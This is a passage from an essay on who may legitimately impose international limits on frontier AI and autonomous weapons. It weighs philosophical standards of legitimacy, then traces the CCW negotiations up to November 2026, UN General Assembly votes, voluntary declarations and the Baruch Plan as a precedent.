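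Suppose Uruguay's AI regulator has a dozen staff. Uruguay already has good reason not to host a training run that would give criminals a tool for shutting down power grids, but the regulator's staff cannot reliably tell a dangerous run from a harmless one. If an international inspectorate gets this right more often, Uruguay does better by following the inspectorate's rulings, even when its own staff would have decided differently.

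Raz's second condition, as Scherz explains in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, is that the test applies only where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself. An expert might choose a better spouse for someone than that person would, but this does not give the expert authority over whom the person marries. Scherz concludes that states have a similar private sphere, but a small one, because nearly everything a government decides affects its own citizens or foreigners. A country's use of AI tutors in its schools might fall inside this sphere, but training a model that could help attack other countries' power grids would not.

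Raz's test can give different answers for different subjects and different states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this allows a powerful state to claim an exemption. An American government could argue that it would gain nothing by following an inspectorate because its own scientists understand frontier models better than any inspectorate does. But the test concerns how well a state acts on its reasons, and a government that understands a danger can still ignore it when a rival is catching up. The leading states may therefore need an outside authority as much as smaller states such as Uruguay do.

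Disputed expertise is a bigger problem for the theory. Governments disagree about how dangerous frontier models are and whose assessment to trust. Scherz draws on the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who argues that on many political questions nobody has sufficiently justified beliefs about what to do, so people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. International experts may also be biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study that found a close match between International Court of Justice judges' decisions in disputes and their home countries' votes in the General Assembly.

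Raz replies that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", since they cannot reliably follow a good authority unless they can recognise it. This requirement narrows what an AI inspectorate could claim. It could build a track record on questions whose answers others can check, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of control system. It would find it much harder to show that it was right about the chance of humans losing control of a future model, and a government that doubted its estimate would have no track record to consult.

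Scott Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test is inadequate for political authorities. As *The Limits of Razian Authority* summarises the objection, the test would not deny legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator. Some of Raz's defenders reply that people have reason to treat one another publicly as equals, which a dictator's subjects could not do by obeying him. According to Scherz, Hershovitz thinks this reply would save Raz's theory only by leaving it without content, because any rival theory of legitimacy could then count as a version of it.

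### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies that are not governments but issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them, such as the World Trade Organization and the Security Council. The standard combines the consent of democracies with three substantive criteria.

The first requirement is minimal moral acceptability, which means the institution must not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, including physical security and freedom from slavery. An AI inspectorate would fail this requirement if it kept giving whistleblowers' names to governments that then jailed them.

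The second criterion is comparative benefit. The institution must provide something that states could not get without it, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a clearly better alternative is feasible. An inspectorate that could enter data centres in Chile but not in Texas or Inner Mongolia would struggle to meet this criterion, however fair its procedures were.

The third is institutional integrity, meaning that what the institution does must roughly match its stated aims and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane's main example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which in the 1990s let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government, and UN bodies did not follow their own procedures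 for holding officials to account. Buchanan and Keohane also cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund repeatedly relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI inspectorate could easily lose its integrity in the same way if it excused a chipmaking state's allies.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. It may fall short on one criterion and still be legitimate if the alternatives are worse and it is able and willing to correct the fault.

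Buchanan and Keohane think the problem with global institutions is usually accountability to the wrong people, rather than the lack of accountability that critics often complain about. For a long time, the World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors, but this did little for the people living with its projects. Accountability requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone who can penalize it if it does not. Outsiders should also be able to challenge who holds that power.

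Judging whether an institution is legitimate requires information that it may prefer to keep to itself. Buchanan and Keohane therefore treat secrecy as a warning sign, and they presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it.

This part of the standard is hard to apply to strategic AI. An inspectorate could not publish a navy's targeting software, and a detailed report on how a model had broken into a water system would help anyone planning to do the same. Buchanan and Keohane treat openness as a presumption that can be rebutted, and they accept that negotiating in public can encourage posturing. The inspectorate could publish its procedures and the number of inspections that governments had refused, and let security-cleared auditors from several countries examine the rest. The public would then depend on the auditors, which seems tolerable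 as long as the inspected governments do not choose all of them.

Another difficulty is that a standard based on the consent of democracies gives China's consent no special weight. China's participation would still matter for comparative benefit, because a limit without China would achieve little. But this treats the Chinese government as a practical obstacle rather than a party with a right to be consulted, and it would be unlikely to join an institution on that basis. Buchanan and Keohane also concede that avoiding rights violations does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions. They leave that dispute to open, informed argument within and around the institution, which helps only if poorer countries can take part.

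### A say for those affected

Democratic standards hold that people who must live under a rule should have an equal say in making it, so a good result is not enough to make the rule-maker legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz cannot explain why a democratic decision might give people a moral reason to comply that does not depend on the decision producing the best outcome.

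Existing AI diplomacy does badly by this standard. Natorski observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. A body open to all states would clearly be an improvement, but it would still have to decide how to count their votes.

If each state has one vote, people in small states have far more voting weight than people in large ones. Nauru has about 12,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, so one Nauruan has the weight of over 100,000 Indians. A two-thirds majority of UN members could represent only around a tenth of the world's population. Many of the governments casting the votes were also not freely elected. If each person had one vote instead, India and China would have more than a third of the total, and many small nations would expect to lose every vote that mattered to them.

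According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed that a world law should need majorities of the General Assembly's members, of their combined populations, of the Security Council, and of its permanent members. Under this rule, neither a large group of tiny states nor India and China together could pass a compute ceiling alone. One permanent member could no longer block it, but three could. The international lawyer Thomas Franck suggested adding a second, directly elected chamber to the General Assembly.

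Neither plan solves the problem that some states have far more at stake than others. A ceiling on training would cost Nauru's industry nothing and might cost American companies many billions of dollars. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano opposes global democracy partly for this reason, and because some groups would probably be in a permanent minority. He prefers a fair association of democratic states that bind themselves by agreement. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, replies that equal votes despite unequal stakes would be equally a problem in such an association. In his view, the association's real advantage is that states may decide whether to enter an agreement, which brings consent back into a democratic theory.

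Another reason Buchanan and Keohane are sceptical of global democracy is that there is no worldwide political community used to discussing common problems and deciding them together. Even if one existed, a world authority strong enough to enforce its decisions would be dangerous. Kant feared that a single power ruling all nations would end in "soulless despotism", and Raz finds in *The Future of State Sovereignty* (2017) that advocates of progress towards world government recognise many current defects but are blind to the evils of world government. An agency with the power to enter every data centre in the world would deserve some of the same suspicion.

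### Legalised hegemony

The Security Council's veto is hard to justify by any of these standards, but the great powers would not have joined the UN without it. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, Simpson (2004) describes how international law since the early nineteenth century has combined the principle of sovereign equality with special positions for great powers, an arrangement he calls legalised hegemony. Under his definition, restated in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2013), smaller states recognise a powerful elite's superior status as a political fact, and this recognition gives rise to constitutional privileges, rights and duties. Members of this elite deal with one another roughly as equals.

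Legalised hegemony differs from plain dominance, such as American control over the supply of chips, because other states recognise it. When the United States vetoes a resolution, it exercises a right that every UN member accepted in the Charter.

The case for such privileges is mostly practical. No limit on frontier models would work without the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and neither is likely to let a majority of states with no such laboratories control its own. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and this badly weakened the League's authority. Simpson notes that even Pieter Kooijmans, a Dutch jurist who wrote a book on the legal equality of states, accepted that law must recognise some inequalities for the legal order to succeed. Legal form can also restrain privileged states, because they have to cast a veto in a meeting,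 under known rules and in front of the other members.

However, states may recognize a rule-maker largely because they are resigned to it. Simpson quotes the German jurist Heinrich Triepel, who wrote in 1938 that hegemony exists when oppression has turned into "a feeling of joyful subordination". Few governments would say they feel that way about the veto. Privileges also tend to outlast the power that justified them. Britain and France have had permanent seats on the Security Council since 1945, while India, now the most populous country, has none. The ranking of AI powers may change much faster than the balance of power has since 1945.

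Privileged states may also claim more than others granted them. Simpson suggests that one could read the doctrine of pre-emptive self-defence, in its broadest form, as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. The AI equivalent would be a leading power claiming the right to bomb or sabotage a foreign data centre because of what someone might train there. Smaller states would not have granted it that right by accepting its permanent seat on an AI council.

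The practical case supports giving the leading powers only enough of a voice to keep them in, and they may ask for more. A blocking vote on new restrictions might be necessary, but letting them block an inspector's finding that they had broken existing restrictions would defeat the purpose of inspection. Any such privilege should lapse after a fixed period unless the other members renew it.

### Five possible rule-makers

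Suppose each of five bodies tried to impose the rule from the beginning of this section, which bans training above a set threshold until outside inspectors approve the precautions. The table gives a rough judgement of each body's right to impose it.

| Rule-maker | Consent of states | Raz | Buchanan and Keohane | A say for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI developer | None, apart from contracts | Narrow technical questions only | Weak | None |
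| One leading state | Only from states that agree | Some states, on some questions | Weak on accountability | Its own citizens at most |
| Two leading states together | Only from states that agree | Stronger, because they can coordinate | High benefit, weak accountability | About a fifth of humanity at most |
| Security Council | Yes, through the Charter | Good on private groups, poor on its permanent members | Mixed, with doubts about integrity | Fifteen governments, five with vetoes |
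| Treaty body open to all | Yes, except from non-members | Depends on its staff and access | Potentially the best, if the leading powers join | Broad, but population counts for nothing |

A developer can limit its own customers by contract, a power at issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. That power gives it no right to tell a foreign government what other companies may train. A developer may well know more than anyone else about how its own model behaves, so Raz's test could support following its technical advice, for instance on which safety feature not to disable. But if it set a training threshold, its rivals would have good reason to suspect that it had chosen the number to suit its own next model. Executives have addressed the Security Council, but a developer remains accountable mainly to its owners and its home government.

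A single leading state has the scientists to judge a model and, if it controls the supply of chips, the means to enforce a threshold effectively. Effectiveness counts under Raz's test, because states gain little by following a coordinator that everyone else ignores. But Buchanan and Keohane find even a well-run democracy deeply flawed, because its government answers to its own public and can disregard foreigners whom its decisions seriously affect. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, and their voters could reward a president for a threshold that kept every other country behind.

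When two states lead in AI, each has a reason to catch the other cheating. A common threshold would also cover most of the companies able to cross it, so other countries could reasonably adopt the same number. But both leaders have an interest in keeping other countries from catching up. Their supervision of each other would be least reliable on this point, because neither would object to a rule that kept India or France behind them both.

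The Security Council has the clearest legal claim over states that dislike the rule, but their consent is old and hard to take back. Some countries joined the UN more than eighty years ago, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers generally understand the Charter not to let members leave unilaterally. The Council's integrity is also in doubt. Buchanan and Keohane argue that its legitimacy suffers if its voting procedure keeps it from achieving one of its main stated goals, stopping mass violations of human rights. A similar failure is likely if a permanent member breaks an AI limit. Some scholars have proposed letting the International Court of Justice review the Council's resolutions. This would help a state or person wrongly accused of a breach, but it would not overcome a veto.

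A treaty body open to all states has the best prospects of meeting most of the criteria, but open membership doesn't guarantee good conduct. The UN Commission on Human Rights included notorious abusers, Libya chaired it in 2003, and by 2006 it was so discredited that the UN replaced it. Buchanan and Keohane mention this as a sign that those in charge of an institution may not be serious about its purpose. An AI body could likewise elect a state with a secret military AI programme to chair its inspection committee. And if the leading AI powers stayed out, many states might still consent to the body's rules, but they would have no strategic AI for it to inspect.

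### Where the standards disagree

Suppose a frontier model helps criminals black out several cities, and within a week the United States and China announce a training threshold and cut off chips to anyone who exceeds it. Most states have neither agreed nor had a say, so by the consent and democratic tests, the two governments have no right to rule them. Raz's test might still support the threshold if small countries would protect their people better by following it than by drafting their own. Buchanan and Keohane's standard would allow states to accept it temporarily if there was no workable alternative and the two governments were willing to correct the arrangement's faults. Such a rule should have an expiry date, and other states should help write its replacement, so that the emergency does not become an argument for permanent control by two governments.

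Theories of legitimacy also disagree about whether a good treaty binds states that refuse to join. Suppose 150 countries, including the United States and China, accept inspections, but one rich state with cheap electricity refuses and offers its data centres to companies that want to avoid them. Under a strict consent theory, that state owes the others nothing. Under Raz's test, it could still owe compliance, because it already has reasons not to endanger its neighbours and would act on those reasons better by admitting the inspectors. Scherz, starting from the equal autonomy of persons, similarly concludes that states have reason to join and comply with arrangements that protect other peoples' freedom as well as their own.

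Dworkin goes further with his principle of salience. If many states with a large combined population have agreed on a code of practice, other states have at least a provisional duty to subscribe to it, as long as wider adoption would make both the subscribing state and the international order more legitimate. His critics object that he derives this duty from an imaginary court with compulsory jurisdiction and effective sanctions, and it is not obvious what follows for a world without one. Still, agreement among 150 countries would be good evidence that a state's refusal to join was hard to defend. It would also give those countries a moral argument for withholding chips from that state's data centres, even though it had broken no treaty.

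## Choosing where to negotiate

Governments that want a limit open to every state must choose a forum in which to negotiate it, and each forum has its own rule for adopting a text. Suppose Austria proposes a sentence saying that a human must approve every target before a drone attacks it. In a forum that works by consensus, a text passes only if no government objects, so Russia has good reason to attend and can insist on removing the sentence. In a forum that votes, a majority can adopt the sentence over Russia's objection, but Russia can then refuse to join the treaty. In a voluntary declaration, Austria and states that agree with it could publish the sentence within months, but a signatory that changed its mind would break no legal duty.

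### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They add rules by adopting protocols, which requires consensus. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies widely used them. The parties can therefore act early, at least when no major power badly wants the weapon.

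Several major powers want autonomous weapons. Parties to the CCW have discussed these weapons since 2014, and Busby and Cuthbertson's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (2018) reports that South Korea, Israel and Australia joined the United States and Russia in blocking progress towards a treaty. The CCW's five-yearly review conference in December 2021 also ended without a decision to negotiate, although a majority of countries favoured a ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021). Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). The United States had argued that the weapons might bring benefits, such as greater precision.

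In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The next month, the CCW's parties gave their expert group until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", though nobody had yet committed to negotiating the instrument itself. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (Stop Killer Robots, 2023) that some states hoped the long timetable would keep the subject away from the General Assembly, where they have no veto.

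If that was the aim, it partly succeeded. The Assembly arranged informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. But Stop Killer Robots complains in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the Assembly's next resolution ordered no more consultations and mostly supported the expert group's work in Geneva. In September 2025, 42 states told that group they were ready to negotiate from its draft.

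The expert group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. The price of consensus was high, however. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on removing references to:

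- the design and development of the weapons
- international law other than the law of war
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

If the words on design were cut, a rule might apply to the officer who launches a drone but barely to the company that trained its software. A text limited to the law of war would also leave out police who used the same drone against protesters in peacetime. And if nobody has to make a weapon's choices traceable, investigators may be unable to find out why it attacked a bus.

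Support for negotiations grew even as the text got shorter. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties in favour in August, and by the end of the September session there were 70, a majority of the 128 parties.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same morning. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that delegates could not adopt an agenda because Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, Russia wanted only to make observers wait until the end of the session to speak, and no other state supported the demand. Either way, Russia alone pushed much of the week into informal meetings.

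Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes how some states held up meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers. The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a government can stop a debate about weapons without having to defend its own weapons.

Once the delegates turned to substance, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process that would end in non-binding guidelines. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* reports that 95 of the 128 parties favoured a treaty.

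The talks ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years, and their expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Clubic attributes the objection to Russia.

The type of document a mandate names may matter more than the verb it uses. In 2019 the General Assembly created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty five years later. But that mandate named a convention from the start, while an "instrument" could be a treaty, a code of conduct or a statement of intentions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding text was "still open; it's not closed", according to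 A News. The wording does leave it open, but any one of the 128 parties can rule it out in 2028, and Guterres, who set the 2026 target, leaves office at the end of this year.

The long argument over autonomous weapons also weakened oversight of existing rules. Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how parties were carrying out the Convention, at a time when civilian casualties were rising in several wars.

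### Where the main military powers stand

Russia says it supports the CCW. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate reaffirmed its commitment to the Convention and welcomed the expert group's work in a 2025 statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee. On the opening day in Geneva, its representative promised "full, positive and constructive support". This support is consistent with opposing a treaty, since a state that opposes one has good reason to prefer the forum where it holds a veto.

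**The United States** also opposes binding rules. But according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, diplomats in the talks thought the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept, while Russia was obstructing the talks in bad faith. The American delegates told the conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but would not commit to a treaty. **Israel** opposed binding rules too, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*.

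**China's** position is less clear. It abstained on the Assembly's resolutions in 2025 and 2026, and the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described its position to AFP as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Yet in Geneva, according to the Guardian, it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Its definitions help explain how it can do both. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it later defined the unacceptable kind as one that, among other things, nobody can switch off once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept a binding protocol built on its own definition and give up very little.

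**India** doubted the need for a treaty in 2021, and Clubic lists both India and South Korea as backing the opponents in 2026. India did not vote against the Assembly's resolution that October, so it may object to being bound rather than to holding talks.

The reports disagree most about America's allies. According to Antena 3, the Guardian names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as developers of AI weapons that resisted a binding law and argued for a voluntary agreement. But a report by the American broadcaster NPR, cited by IBTimes UK, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules. France may appear on both sides because it promoted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an unsigned and therefore weak source.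 One reporter could have heard about the binding provisions and another about the non-binding ones. There is no such explanation for Germany, and it would be unwise to count it as a firm supporter of either side.

### What the Assembly votes show

The General Assembly's recommendations on disarmament start as drafts in its First Committee, where all members discuss them each autumn. The drafts then go to the full Assembly, usually in December.

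| Subject | Body and date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |
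| Military AI in general | First Committee, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI in general | First Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | First Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

The Arms Control Association gives 166 votes in favour of the 2025 text on military AI, while Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists 163. Both report five votes against and five abstentions. The count of 163 for October 2026 is better supported, because both AFP and the ICRC give it.

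Full Assembly totals are often higher than committee totals because more delegations turn up, so the October 2026 committee vote should be compared with the committee's 156 votes in favour in November 2025. Support rose by seven votes, although the request had become more demanding. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to complete their list of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 one called for the negotiations themselves. This increase is the best evidence in the voting totals that the majority is sincere.

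A treaty joined only by the 164 states that supported the December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons would not cover many of the most important weapons factories. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The seven abstainers included China, Iran and Turkey, all major exporters of military drones.

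An important state can also change its vote while the total stays about the same. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only North Korea and Russia opposed the resolution on military AI in November 2024. The United States voted for it. A year later the United States voted no, though the number of yes votes had hardly changed. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the American delegation's claim that trying to settle AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

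No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution on nuclear command. China, India and Pakistan abstained in the full Assembly, and the other six voted against it.

Voting for a resolution also commits a government to much less than joining a treaty. In December 2025, 119 states voted for a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but only 74 had become parties to the treaty by that October. The vote on the cluster munitions treaty was 138 to 2, although that treaty has only a little over 110 parties. Some states also attach conditions to their yes votes. India supported the 2025 text on military AI, but its Permanent Mission to the UN stated in *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) that India accepts no obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea neither opposed nor abstained in the December 2025 vote on autonomous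 weapons, but the Guardian reported that they took the opposing side in the debate in Geneva.

A majority of this size is still useful because it makes it hard for Russia or the United States to claim that the world is evenly divided, and it is large enough to open treaty negotiations in the Assembly without their permission. But planners cannot infer from it how many governments would ratify the resulting treaty, or whether any Russian or American drones would operate differently afterwards.

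### Voluntary declarations

Some governments have tried to avoid both vetoes and absences by asking states to endorse principles without legal force. The Netherlands and South Korea began the main series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" that also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. When the third summit closed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present had signed its declaration, and both the United States and China had declined.

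Participation fell as the texts became more specific, so states still disagreed even though the texts imposed no legal duties. The lack of legal duties did make it easy to leave, since the American government only had to decline to sign the 2026 declaration, whereas a state withdrawing from a treaty has to give notice and explain why.

The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched at the first summit, has lasted better. Under its principles, states should review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by late 2024. Most were American allies or partners, and China, Russia and India were not among them. To win this support, Washington dropped a commitment to human control over nuclear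 decisions, which was in the February 2023 version but not in the final text that other governments endorsed that November.

Such a declaration helps an armed force that already wants to test its software properly, because it gives officers from different countries a common vocabulary and a reason to compare methods. It does much less about an armed force that wants to skimp on testing, because endorsing states submit to no inspections and a rival cannot know whether they have kept their promises. The Declaration's principles could supply good wording for a later treaty, though governments that dislike the United States may resist a text it wrote.

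### Leaving the CCW for a separate treaty

After the Geneva conference, some observers and former military officials urged states to be ready to start a new process outside the CCW. The ban on anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them, is one of two well-known precedents. In May 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only to restrict these mines. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. They wrote the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and refused to sign when it did not get one, but 122 states signed that December.

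Negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, went similarly. The CCW's 2006 review conference failed to open negotiations on a treaty, so Norway started separate talks in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in those negotiations, told the Guardian that a treaty on autonomous weapons could be ready in fifteen months, the time the cluster munitions talks took.

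The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of both treaties. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined both, even though some of them had large stockpiles to destroy. The Guardian now lists all four among the countries resisting a binding rule on autonomous weapons, so a new treaty might start with fewer militarily capable members than the earlier ones had. Supporters of a treaty can also be inconsistent. Brazil, one of the seven states that proposed negotiations in Geneva, has produced cluster munitions and never joined the ban on them.

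The treaties changed a good deal in practice. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and by the end of 2023 parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks. Some outsiders also changed their behaviour. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and its last maker of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013. Clearance programmes and the end of several wars explain part of the fall, but the landmine treaty encouraged donors to pay for much of the clearance.

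War has reversed some of this progress. Recorded casualties again exceeded 6,000 in 2024. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and both sides have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed the next year to send anti-personnel mines. Any stigma the treaties created did not stop states that had not joined from using these weapons once they seemed militarily necessary.

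Several members then left. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty. Ukraine could not leave so easily, because a withdrawal from the landmine treaty does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. About 160 parties remain in the landmine treaty. The Assembly's resolution supporting it passed by 159 votes to 1 in the month the Baltic states left, so a planner who looked only at votes would have missed the withdrawals.

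These departures raise a problem of equality. The landmine treaty sets the same rules for Finland and Portugal, but Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, which rejected the treaty, and Portugal does not. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would also burden Russia's neighbours more than other members, and probably more heavily than the landmine treaty does. In 1997, generals could plausibly argue that they could manage without mines, but in Ukraine jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack alone.

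A narrower treaty would be easier for such states to follow. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and only restrict the rest. According to Clubic, the ICRC believes that ships' missile defences, which have fired without human intervention for decades far from civilians, can comply with the law of war. Under rules like these, Finland could keep an autonomous system that attacks tanks if it met the restrictions, but would have to give up one that targets soldiers on foot.

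The value of a separate treaty also depends on how many states can build what it limits. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even to make, unlike nuclear weapons. If dozens of countries can produce them, each country that joins removes a possible user or supplier, much as happened with mines. Few states can train frontier models, so a separate ban on training them would limit hardly anyone if the United States and China stayed out. The CCW is not an alternative for such a ban, since it deals with conventional weapons, and its parties have struggled for over a decade with autonomous weapons, which are plainly within its scope.

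The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, suggests how to combine consensus with voting. Governments negotiated it by consensus until Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text that March. Within a week, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China, which had helped shape the text, abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined.

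Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same by announcing now that, if the CCW fails in 2028, they will take the best available draft to the Assembly. Russia and the United States would then know that vetoing a treaty in the CCW might lead to a stricter text in the Assembly, where they could not win changes by threatening to block it. The threat would be credible only if enough of the 95 parties that backed a treaty were prepared to carry it out without the United States, and Britain, France, Germany and Japan have given little sign that they are.

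## Choosing who administers the limit

Once states have agreed on a limit, someone has to apply it. Suppose a treaty requires approval for training above a compute threshold, and a company in Hyderabad wants to train a model well above it. An international authority might refuse because only the authority may own data centres that large. An inspectorate might let the company go ahead, visit the site and report what it found. India's own regulator might decide, while an international organisation checked that the regulator was competent. Or the company might have to send its engineers to a laboratory run jointly by many governments. Each arrangement has a precedent in another technology, at least as a proposal. They differ in who votes, what the body may order, and why a state would accept it.

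### An authority that owns the technology

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not keep countries from building atomic bombs. The same mines and plants served peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with them. The group proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any government that ran such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its intentions.

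President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, took the plan to the United Nations that June and added a provision that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that had broken the agreement. The veto would remain for other subjects. In return for giving up their own programmes, countries would get atomic power from plants that the authority would spread around the world, and the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

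The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing Baruch's order by banning the bomb first, destroying all stocks within three months, and introducing controls afterwards. Under Baruch's timetable, foreigners would have surveyed Soviet uranium and visited Soviet factories while only the United States had the bomb. Moscow also expected the Americans and their allies to have a majority on any new authority, which could decide how much atomic power the Soviet economy received. The veto was Moscow's main protection in the United Nations, where it usually lost votes, and Baruch was asking it to give up the veto on the subject that mattered most.

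In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked the plan in the Security Council. Better terms might not have won Soviet support, because Stalin already had a bomb programme, which tested its first weapon in August 1949.

Baruch was right that a state able to veto its own punishment is hardly bound. But giving up the veto would be hardest for whichever power expects to be outvoted, and on AI that could be either the United States or China. The dispute over timing would probably return too. A country with the leading models would offer to hand them over once inspectors were working everywhere, and its rival would want the handover before inspections began.

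Ownership is also harder to arrange for AI than it was for uranium. Governments ran the atomic programmes of 1946, whereas private companies own most of today's large data centres and use them for email and hospital records as well as training. The authority would have to buy these buildings or persuade governments to seize them. It would then have to guard its models against thieves, who can copy a model without removing the original. If it succeeded, it would have the world's only frontier models, and whoever controlled its board would be more powerful than any company is now.

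### An agency that inspects

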